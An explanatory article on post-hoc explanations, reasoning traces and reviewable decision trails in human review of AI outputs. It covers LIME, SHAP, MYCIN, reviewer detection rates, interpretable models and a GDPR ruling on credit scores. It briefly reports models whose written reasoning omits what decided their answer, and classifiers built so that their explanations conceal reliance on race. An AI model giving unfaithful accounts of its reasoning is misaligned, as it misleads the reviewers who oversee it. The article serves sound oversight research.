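# Post-hoc Explanations and Reviewable Reasoning Trails in Human Review of AI Outputs

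## What reviewers of AI outputs are given, and how their review is measured

Human review of AI outputs means that a person checks what an AI system produces before anyone acts on it. For example, a radiologist looks over a computer's reading of a scan, a programmer reads code that a model has written, and a clerk confirms or overturns a recommended refusal. Reviewers seldom have time to redo the work, so they rely on what comes with the output. This may be a record of the steps that led to the result or an explanation written afterwards to account for it, and the two can look much alike on a screen.

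Three questions about an explanation or reasoning trail are easily confused: whether it accurately describes the system that produced the output, whether a reviewer can check its steps, and whether reviewers who have it catch more errors than reviewers who don't. A yes to one doesn't answer the other two.

### One expense claim

Suppose an employee claims £186 for a dinner with clients. The firm's AI system, a language model connected to the claims software, advises refusing the claim, and a finance officer has to confirm or overturn the recommendation.

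She may get nothing but the word "refuse". Then she can trust it, or open the claim and do the whole job herself.

The officer may get a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of why a system gave an output. The system itself or another method produces this account after the output. One kind, a *feature attribution*, gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. For example, a statistical method might give 0.6 to the amount, 0.3 to the Friday date and 0.1 to the restaurant. Or the officer might ask the model for its reason and read, "The claim exceeds the limit for client meals." That may be true, but it doesn't show whether the limit had anything to do with the refusal.

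She may get a *reasoning trace*, or *chain of thought*, which is the text a language model writes on the way to its answer. It might read, "Client dinner, three people, limit £50 a head, so £150. The claim is £186. A Friday night, possibly personal. Refuse." Users often see only a summary of this text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that the visible "thinking" text is always a summary of the raw chain of thought, and that a setting can leave it out. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide for people who run that downloadable model, describes how to pass on the raw text, a feature the company withheld from the models it hosts.

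Or she may get a *reviewable trail*, a record made while the output was being produced, whose steps a reviewer can check against sources, rules, calculations or logged actions. Here it would hold the image of the receipt, the clause of the expenses policy that sets a limit of £50 a head, and the calculation that three diners are allowed £150, so the £186 claim is £36 over. The officer can catch the mistake without learning anything about the inside of the model. She opens the receipt and sees that it lists four diners, so the limit was £200 and the claim is within it.

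A reasoning trace counts as a reviewable trail only where a reviewer can check its steps in this way. If the receipt and the clause were attached, most of the trace above would qualify. The remark about a Friday night would not, because the reviewer would have nothing to check it against.

Part of a trail can come from software that the model does not control. This software can keep an *action log* of inputs, model version, documents retrieved, tools called and human edits. If the model had fetched last year's policy, with last year's limit, the log would show it. But ordinary logs tend to omit information a reviewer needs. TechTarget, a trade publication, distinguishes an audit trail, which shows that someone approved something and when, from a "decision trail", which also preserves the evidence, the applicable rule, how the AI interpreted the evidence, and what the human reviewer saw and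 changed. For example, a manager who approves a hire from an AI summary of an interview leaves a complete audit trail even if the summary omitted an important answer.

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) use the term "reviewability" for the idea that the whole process should leave such records. Drawing on how English courts review official decisions, they ask for records of how an organisation commissioned, built, used and investigated a system. They argue against relying on explanations of the model alone because the fault often lies elsewhere, in the purpose someone chose or an assumption someone made. For example, if a policy file is outdated, even a flawless account of how the model applied the old limit would not reveal that the limit was old.

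A record can be complete in form and still be false. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, tested this by making 164 variants of three invented decision records, each variant with one defect. The automatic format check rejected every variant that lacked a required field and none of the others. It also passed a record whose claim, rule and limits were all blank. No check on the record alone can establish that its contents are true, so a reviewer needs evidence from outside it, as the officer needed the receipt. A record written after the decision may be accurate, but Brandes points out that a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation.

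### Faithful, plausible, checkable

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation or trace reports what determined the output. *Plausibility* is how convincing it seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept conflating the two, and gave an example where they clearly differ. If a program that explains another model's decisions is trained on explanations that people wrote, it will learn to produce text that people find convincing, but nothing in the training makes that text match what the other model computed.

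The harm an unfaithful explanation does depends on how it is used. If a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to provide. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, however carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation approximates and so loses information. They ask researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and inputs.

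*Checkability* is how far a reviewer can test each step without trusting the system that wrote it. It depends on the text, the reviewer and what she has available to check it against. The officer can check "four diners" against a receipt, but she cannot test "merchant risk 0.7".

A reasoning trace can misrepresent how a model reached its answer and still contain an argument that a reviewer can check. Suppose a model is asked whether 391 is prime, and it answers no and writes that 391 = 17 × 23. It may have memorised that 391 is not prime and added the factors without having used them; experiments have found models leaving out of their written reasoning what decided the answer. The reviewer can still confirm the answer by multiplying 17 by 23. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that distinguishes how accurately an explanation describes a model's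 decision-making from whether it gives a correct argument for the task, which is independent of the model. However, such a check covers only the case in hand. It doesn't show how the model will treat the next number, which someone approving the system for general use would want to know.

An explanation can also be faithful but unreadable. A list of every multiplication a language model performed would be a faithful account of its answer, but for a model with billions of parameters, the list would have billions of entries for each word of output, and no officer could use it. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper strongly critical of much of the field, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation with perfect fidelity and completeness would simply be the original model. Shortening the explanation makes it useful but also introduces error. Trails can have similar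 problems. Cobbe and colleagues warn that indiscriminate record-keeping can itself make a process opaque, and that incomplete records can point a reviewer to the wrong place. They want records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the particular people who will read them.

### MYCIN and the case for a separate explanation

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and their treatment. It came closer than most modern systems to giving an account of its reasoning that was both faithful and short enough to read. Its medical knowledge consisted largely of if-then rules obtained from experts. In the program's English translation of one rule, if an organism's gram stain is negative and its shape is a coccus, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The number is a certainty factor, which measures how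 strongly the experts believed the conclusion when the conditions were met.

As it worked, MYCIN built what its designers called a history tree. Each node was a goal, such as identifying the organism, and recorded the questions asked, the rules tried, and whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977) includes a consultation in which a physician uses the tree. MYCIN has asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists what it has already established (a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen), and displays Rule 037: if the patient did *not* catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family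 of gut bacteria. When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves up one level in the tree to Rule 003, which uses the category to identify the organism.

The HOW command works in the opposite direction, tracing the reasoning behind what the program has already concluded. If the physician asks how MYCIN established the organism's relation to oxygen, it lists Rule 027 with its certainty factors. For the gram stain, which the physician entered, MYCIN displays "You said so" and the number of the question where it was entered.

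The program's design nearly guaranteed that these answers were faithful, because it translated into English the same rules that had produced the conclusion, and the history tree recorded which of them had fired. The one exception was the code that decided which rules to try. The explanation routines did not read that code; programmers had built their own knowledge of it into the routines by hand. Physicians could also check much of what the answers said. A physician who had mistyped the gram stain, for example, could find the error at the bottom of the chain by comparing the entry with the laboratory report.

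A physician could not check why a MYCIN rule deserved belief. *Rule 037*, for example, rests on facts about which bacteria circulate in hospitals, and MYCIN did not contain those facts. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective from the MYCIN project, identifies this missing "support knowledge" as a major source of inadequate answers, and says it hurt students most because they did not already know the medicine behind the rules. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, adds that nobody at first considered this a defect, because printing any readable explanation from a recorded trace was already an advance. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, also observe that it is very hard to get a coherent argument out of MYCIN when many rules are chained together.

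Such complaints led to a proposal to stop deriving explanations from the trace alone. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that existing explanations did little more than list detailed steps, which helped the engineers who maintained a system far more than the people who used it. They thought an effective explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add further knowledge. Their prototype, REX, filtered clues about how the expert system had reached its result and passed them to a separate module with its own knowledge of the subject. That module assembled a justification, which another part turned into English. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, describes this as separating the line of reasoning the system follows from the line of explanation the explainer presents. If the real method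 is too complicated for a user, the explainer may substitute an easier one. Wick defends this by pointing to human experts, who remember only fragments of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from textbook knowledge when asked.

Kühn and Birk, in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, built a tool that reconstructed lines of reasoning that might justify whichever part of a machining plan the user questioned, rather than relying on the problem-solving trace.

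Wick and Thompson's case is good for a reader who wants to understand a conclusion, but weaker for a reviewer looking for mistakes. If Rule 027 were wrong, MYCIN's HOW would display it. A reconstructed explanation might instead start from the textbook, bypass the faulty rule and reach the same diagnosis by plausible reasoning. That could be valuable evidence that the diagnosis is right, if the reasoning is sound and the physician can check it, but the faulty rule would remain in place for the next patient. Wick did think the method could find some errors, since a failed attempt to justify a rule could expose exceptions to it. Engineers in 1992 could also always compare the explanation with the trace, whereas a neural network has no list of fired rules to check.

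### Counting what reviewers catch

Lacave and Diez write that without explanation, users could not reject a recommendation when it is wrong and would hesitate to accept it when it is right. These two aims can conflict. The MYCIN project listed persuasion among its reasons for explanation, alongside understanding, debugging, education and acceptance, and an explanation that persuades people to accept good advice may also persuade them to accept bad advice. A useful measurement therefore has to measure acceptance of correct recommendations separately from rejection of wrong ones.

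In a hypothetical example, an AI system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Reviewer A sees only the answers, while Reviewer B also reads a persuasive explanation of each.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
| Right answers flagged as wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong answers flagged as wrong | 10 | 4 |
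| Detection rate | 50% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 2.5% |
| Answers judged correctly (of 100) | 82 | 82 |

The *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs flagged as wrong. When people review reasoning traces, the same rates apply to flawed and sound traces. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong AI output, which A does 10 times and B 16 times. Yet both judge 82 of the 100 answers correctly. If an experiment reported only overall accuracy, readers would conclude that the persuasive account made no difference, even though B, who read it, caught fewer than half as many errors as A.

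The tie comes from the mix of right and wrong answers. If p is the share of answers that are wrong, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

accuracy = (1 − p)(1 − F) + pD.

A scores 30 percentage points higher than B on wrong answers and 7.5 lower on right ones, so their overall accuracy is equal when p is 0.2. With the same rates and only 5 wrong answers in 100, A scores 88% and B nearly 94%, so B looks like the better reviewer. Someone who accepted every answer unread would score 95%, more than either. With 50 wrong answers in 100, A scores 70% and B about 59%. As AI systems make fewer errors, overall accuracy favors reviewers who accept answers without checking them, so it is a poor measure of whether reviewers still catch the remaining errors.

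Which reviewer an organisation should prefer depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. In the original 100 answers, A stops six more errors than B but raises six more false alarms. If a false alarm takes a few minutes to recheck and a missed error harms a patient, A is much better. For small expense claims, B could be better.

The rates also help show whether an explanation changes a reviewer's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones or only her willingness to accept answers. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, measures this ability with a number called d′, which is calculated by converting both rates to positions on a standard bell curve and subtracting the false-alarm position from the detection position. On the theory's usual assumptions, A's d′ is about 1.28 and B's is about 1.12. So B is only slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and most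 of the fall in detection comes from a greater willingness to accept answers. An instruction to be more suspicious might therefore recover much of the lost detection, which it could not do if B had lost the ability to see the errors.

*Calibration* is how closely a reviewer's confidence matches how often she is right. If both reviewers say they are 90% sure of each answer they accept, A is close to calibrated, because she is right in 72 of her 82 acceptances (88%). B is overconfident, with 78 right out of 94 (83%).

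To learn whether an explanation or a trail caused any such difference, an experimenter has to know which outputs are wrong, show comparable people the same outputs with and without the extra material, and report both rates. A clear improvement would show that the material helps reviewers, but not that it accurately describes how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights the words that supposedly drove each decision. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

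## A risk score explained by feature scores

A physician using MYCIN could display the rules behind its advice, but a judge who receives a risk score for a defendant usually sees only the number. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, estimates how likely a person is to be arrested again, and its formula is a trade secret. Other risk scores come from neural networks whose formulas are too long for anyone to follow. Feature attribution is a common remedy in both cases.

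Researchers often test attributions on public data about defendants whom COMPAS scored. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) used records of 4,937 defendants with seven features: age, sex, race, number of prior crimes, whether the charge was a misdemeanour or a felony, time in jail, and whether the person reoffended within two years. They trained their own models to predict whether COMPAS would rate each person high or low risk, so attributions for these models do not reveal the formula inside COMPAS.

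### LIME: a simple model around one case

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no access to a model's internals, only the ability to run it on new inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it on the idea that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near a single case. For a 22-year-old defendant with four prior arrests, the procedure is roughly this:

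1. Describe the defendant by features that are either present or absent, such as "under 25" and "more than three prior arrests".
2. Make thousands of variants by switching off random selections of these features.
3. Run each variant through the model and record its score.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the real defendant.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted scores. Its coefficients are the explanation.

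In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]².

Here f is the original model, x is the defendant, z is a variant, and z′ is the variant's list of present and absent features. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the defendant grows, and the user sets the rate with σ. The term Ω penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of features.

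Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models simple enough to read, which classified book and DVD reviews using at most ten features for any review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of the features these models used. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to simple models, but for complicated ones nobody has a true list of the features used to compare against. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

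### SHAP: an average over every order

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. It adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from the average score, before any of the defendant's features are known, then adds the features one at a time and records how much each changes the expected score. The change can depend on which features came earlier, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders:

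φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The attribution of feature i is φᵢ, and n is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the expected score when the features in S are fixed at the defendant's values. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose a risk score uses two features, prior arrests and young age. The score is 30 with neither, 50 with prior arrests alone, 40 with young age alone and 80 with both. Adding prior arrests first raises the score by 20, and young age then raises it by 30. Adding young age first raises the score by 10, and prior arrests then raise it by 40. Each feature's attribution is the average of its two increases, which is (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 for prior arrests and (30 + 10) / 2 = 20 for young age. The two attributions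 and the starting score of 30 add up to 80.

A judge might conclude that without young age the score would be 20 points lower. In fact it would be 30 lower. The two features together add 20 points more than the sum of what each adds alone, and SHAP splits this extra amount evenly between them. An additive score, in which each feature always contributes the same amount, can have the same attributions and behave differently:

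| | Interacting score | Additive score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 30 | 30 |
| Prior arrests only | 50 | 60 |
| Young age only | 40 | 50 |
| Both | 80 | 80 |
| Attribution to prior arrests | 30 | 30 |
| Attribution to young age | 20 | 20 |
| Fall in score without young age | 30 | 20 |

If a court treats 55 or more as high risk, an older defendant with the same arrests would be low risk under the interacting score (50) and still high risk under the additive one (60). The attributions are the same for both scores, so the judge cannot tell from them whether youth decided the classification.

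LIME's feature scores for the interacting risk score depend on how it weights the four combinations. Equal weights would also give 30 and 20. With nearly all the weight on combinations close to the real defendant, the feature scores would approach 40 and 30, which are the falls in the risk score from removing each feature alone. These numbers are an answer to the judge's question, but they add up to 70, while the two features together raise the risk score by only 50.

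Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy three conditions: the attributions add up to the score, missing features get zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also found weights that make a LIME-style regression return exactly these values. The conditions are reasonable for dividing up a score, but none concerns what would happen if a feature changed.

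### Choices behind the numbers

Most models cannot accept a blank for a feature such as age, so SHAP "removes" a feature by replacing its value with values from other people's records. Ideally, these people would resemble the defendant in the features already fixed. To simplify the calculation, however, implementations often assume that features are independent and draw the values at random. This can produce an improbable combination, such as a 19-year-old with twenty prior convictions. Few such people appear in the training data, so the model's scores for them may be close to arbitrary, but SHAP still includes those scores in its average. The variants that LIME generates have the same weakness.

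A feature's SHAP value also depends on the comparison group, or *baseline*. For a linear model with independent features, it is the feature's weight times the difference between the defendant's value and the baseline average. Suppose a linear score adds 5 points for each prior arrest, and a defendant has four. Against a general population averaging one arrest, the four arrests get +15. Against a prison population averaging six, they get −10. Both calculations are correct, but a reader who doesn't know the baseline could take the second to mean that having been arrested lowers the score.

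Exact Shapley values also become infeasible to compute as the number of features grows. Seven features form 128 sets, each of which needs an expected score. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which form over 10³⁹ sets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast for every model as features are added. Some models allow shortcuts, as the linear one above does, but general-purpose software usually estimates the values from a random sample.

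Because LIME relies on sampling, its explanations vary between runs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, describe a defendant from the COMPAS data for whom LIME gave contradictory importances with 100 variants and with 2,000. Ribeiro and colleagues had expected LIME to be fairly robust to sampling variation. BayesLIME, the version Slack, Hilgard and colleagues developed, attaches a range of uncertainty to each importance. With 100 variants, the ranges overlapped so much that no feature stood out, but with 2,000, being female was clearly the most important. Under their formula, halving the width of a range takes four times as many variants. Adding variants removes only the sampling noise. The explanation settles on the best linear approximation, which may still describe the model badly.

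### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to a neural network trained on the COMPAS data: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four methods based on gradients, which measure how fast the score changes with small changes in a feature. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the seven features were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Some pairs of gradient methods agreed closely. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features.

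Agreement between the methods was somewhat higher when Krishna and colleagues counted how many of the top five features two methods shared. But any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, so this measure could not fall below 60%.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. For the interacting score above, attributions of 30 and 20 and attributions of 40 and 30 are both correct, but someone who has to act on an explanation still has to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements at work. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate online study, 86% of responses indicated that practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did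 not know how to resolve the conflict. According to the paper, trusting a misleading explanation could lead to the deployment of a racially biased model. Researchers have built classifiers whose explanations hide their dependence on race.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and still both be misleading.

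### Sanity checks for image explanations

Disagreement alone does not show which method is at fault. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests that can expose some bad methods. A *saliency map* is a feature attribution for images that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered; clinicians reading scans sometimes receive such maps. One test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. The other shuffles the labels on the training images and trains a new model until it has memorised them. A map that reflects what the model has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

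Maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Integrated Gradients, one of the methods Krishna and colleagues tried on the COMPAS data, produced a map of a bird that still looked like the bird after the researchers had randomised several layers, although the signs of the underlying numbers no longer matched the original. Someone judging by eye could easily have accepted the map as an explanation of a network that had lost much of what it had learned.

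*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, found that whether a method passes depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained two objects and only one determined the label. A failure is therefore evidence against a method in the setting tested and may not apply to others. A pass shows only that the map depends on the model, and the map could still be wrong about how the model reached its output.

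### What an attribution cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on attribution methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

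If a risk score depends only on age, completeness requires the attribution to age to equal the score minus the average score. When a 30-year-old's score equals the average, age gets zero, whether the score is flat around 30 or drops steeply at 31. A feature with zero attribution can therefore still affect the score, and increasing a feature with a positive attribution may not raise it.

In the theorem, a user sees only the attributions and uses them to test a hypothesis about the model near one case, for example that the score rises with a certain feature. If the model could be any member of a sufficiently flexible class, no rule for interpreting the attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. This is because completeness ties the attributions to the model's behavior on the baseline, which may be far from the case. Two models can behave the same way on the baseline but differently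 near the defendant, or the reverse.

The proof assumes that features vary over a range, that the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the models can take many different shapes, as neural networks of reasonable size can. The result does not apply to linear models, and for very small changes a plain gradient gives the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments on eight standard datasets, which matters because "guaranteed" is arguably a demanding standard. A rule meets it only by working for every model in the class, including ones nobody would train.

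Their remedy is to decide on the exact question and then run the model many times on the relevant inputs. To learn whether youth decided a score, a reviewer could change the age and run the model again. This would recover the middle rows of the table above, but it requires access to the model, which a judge with only a printed score doesn't have. The reviewer would also have to decide which changes are realistic, since age and criminal record tend to be correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

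In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases, beyond what the prediction alone reveals. SHAP is uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is a decision tree, which could be any size, but it becomes informative if the reader also knows that the tree is shallow. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model has useful local explanations for every case only if the model is already simple, and they prove a version of this for tabular data. But people can often read a simple model directly.

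### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that institutions should use models that people can read instead of trying to explain ones they can't. "Explanations must be wrong," she wrote, because a perfect explanation would be the model itself, a point Afroogh and colleagues later repeated. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which.

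An approximation that closely matches a model's scores may still use the wrong features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears not to be linear, and that it may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. An approximation can use race to predict scores from a formula that does not contain it, though this doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, the philosopher Boris Babic compares such explanations to a court clerk explaining that a judge refused a prisoner parole because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt.

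Rudin's other objections concern how people use the scores. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who can't see the formula may not know to allow for this. People also have to enter more than 130 factors for each defendant. If they mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their data. A post-hoc explanation is a second model, so adding one gives the court two models to troubleshoot.

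Her claim that explanations must be wrong holds for explanations meant to reproduce the model, but not for every statement about it. For example, "Without young age, this score would be 50" is completely true of the interacting score and much shorter than the full formula. LIME and SHAP can mislead because readers can easily mistake their numbers for statements of this kind.

As an alternative to COMPAS, Rudin offers a model that fits in a few lines:

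- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising the share of mistakes on the training data plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. With λ at 0.01, CORELS keeps a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions.

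The list predicts arrest for a 22-year-old man with four prior offences. A judge can see that it would also predict arrest if he were 40 with four offences or 22 with three, but not if he were 40 with three. The explanation is faithful because it is the model itself, and the judge can check the man's age and number of offences against the court record. It doesn't show that he will be arrested, or that his age is a fair reason to detain him. A readable model also doesn't necessarily help people catch errors. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes.

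Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### The developers' reply

Defenders of post-hoc explanations point to their use in debugging, where an explanation can help without being completely faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with LIME's highlighted image regions. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The students learned what was wrong, but the experiment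 included no good classifier, so it can't show whether the explanations would also have made them suspicious of one.

A second experiment measured the benefit more directly. A text classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but only 57.3% on web pages from elsewhere. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. Crowd workers with no background in machine learning then deleted words that seemed irrelevant, and the retrained classifiers did better on the web pages. Workers spent an average of 3.6 minutes on each round of deletions.

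More recent results are mixed. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) planted coughs in recordings so that an emotion classifier would rely on them. The explanations located the coughs well, with an average score of 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) found image shortcuts that conventional attributions fail to expose. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared ways of correcting image classifiers that had learned shortcuts. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. However, many of the methods needed labels showing which images contained the shortcut, and the automated tool for finding these images struggled with complex features.

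A developer is in a much better position than a judge to use an unreliable explanation. If an attribution looks suspicious, she can remove the feature, retrain the model and test it on new data. If the attribution was misleading, she has lost some time. A judge deciding a single defendant's case has no way to run this test.

Many critics accept this distinction. Günther and colleagues consider uninformative explanations less of a problem in debugging than in legal or safety-critical settings. Afroogh and colleagues grant that the tools are useful for debugging, but want experts to verify a system's outputs instead of relying on explanations of them. Rudin wrote that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed that a hospital model relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays.

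Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring think the critics still concede too little. Their paper, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), argues that an inexact explanation can give users a "functional understanding" of a system, and cites an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how changing the inputs would change a model's output. They accept that such explanations cannot reliably reveal when a model depends on a spurious correlation. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) restates the opposing view, that these methods approximate a system's outputs but do not describe how it reasons.

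Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes. In many datasets the outcome is partly random, as with reoffending, where two people with identical records may behave differently. Many different models then perform about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect, and because there are so many, some are likely to be simple. Simple models, in her sense, can include curves, such as a risk of reoffending that falls with age and then levels off. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) cites a comparison that supports her, in which interpretable models predicted recidivism as well as black boxes did.

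The Rashomon effect is also a problem for readable models. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) computes sets of decision trees that are nearly equally good, with COMPAS among its datasets. Two such trees may rate the same defendant differently. Each rating has a short and faithful explanation, but neither explanation gives a reason to prefer one tree to the other.

Rudin's argument is also weaker outside tables of noisy data. Simple models can compete with complex ones when outcomes are partly random, but there is little randomness in whether a photograph contains a chair. She acknowledges that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language, where nobody has a rule list that could replace them.

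## A refused phone contract and the law on explanations and records

A customer whom a company refuses because of a score can't make it use a more readable model, so she needs an account of the decision that she can use to challenge it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law, gives her a right to one. A leading case on what that account must contain began when a customer was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month.

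### The contract and the score

The Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a customer identified only as CK. A mobile operator refused to give her a contract, or to extend one, because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which sells such assessments, had produced it. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

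D&B had told CK little. It had given her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". This information suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused her a phone contract costing €10 a month. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that D&B had broken the GDPR. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna refused to help, saying that D&B had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling. She then took the city to court.

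The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought D&B should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band.

This is close to a reviewable trail for the whole calculation. The expert also wanted D&B to give CK a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the calculation. The Vienna judges asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether the GDPR entitled her to this much. They worried that if people could not check the information, a company could satisfy their right to it by sending them something false.

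### What D&B had to explain

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and a company can't avoid giving one because its system is complex. The Court reasoned that the right to an explanation exists so that people can understand decisions a machine has taken alone well enough to contest them effectively, as the GDPR allows.

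The words "actually applied" in effect mean that the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible account of a calculation that D&B didn't use would not be enough. If the Vienna court found that the score behind the refusal differed from the one D&B had reported to CK, D&B would also have to explain the difference.

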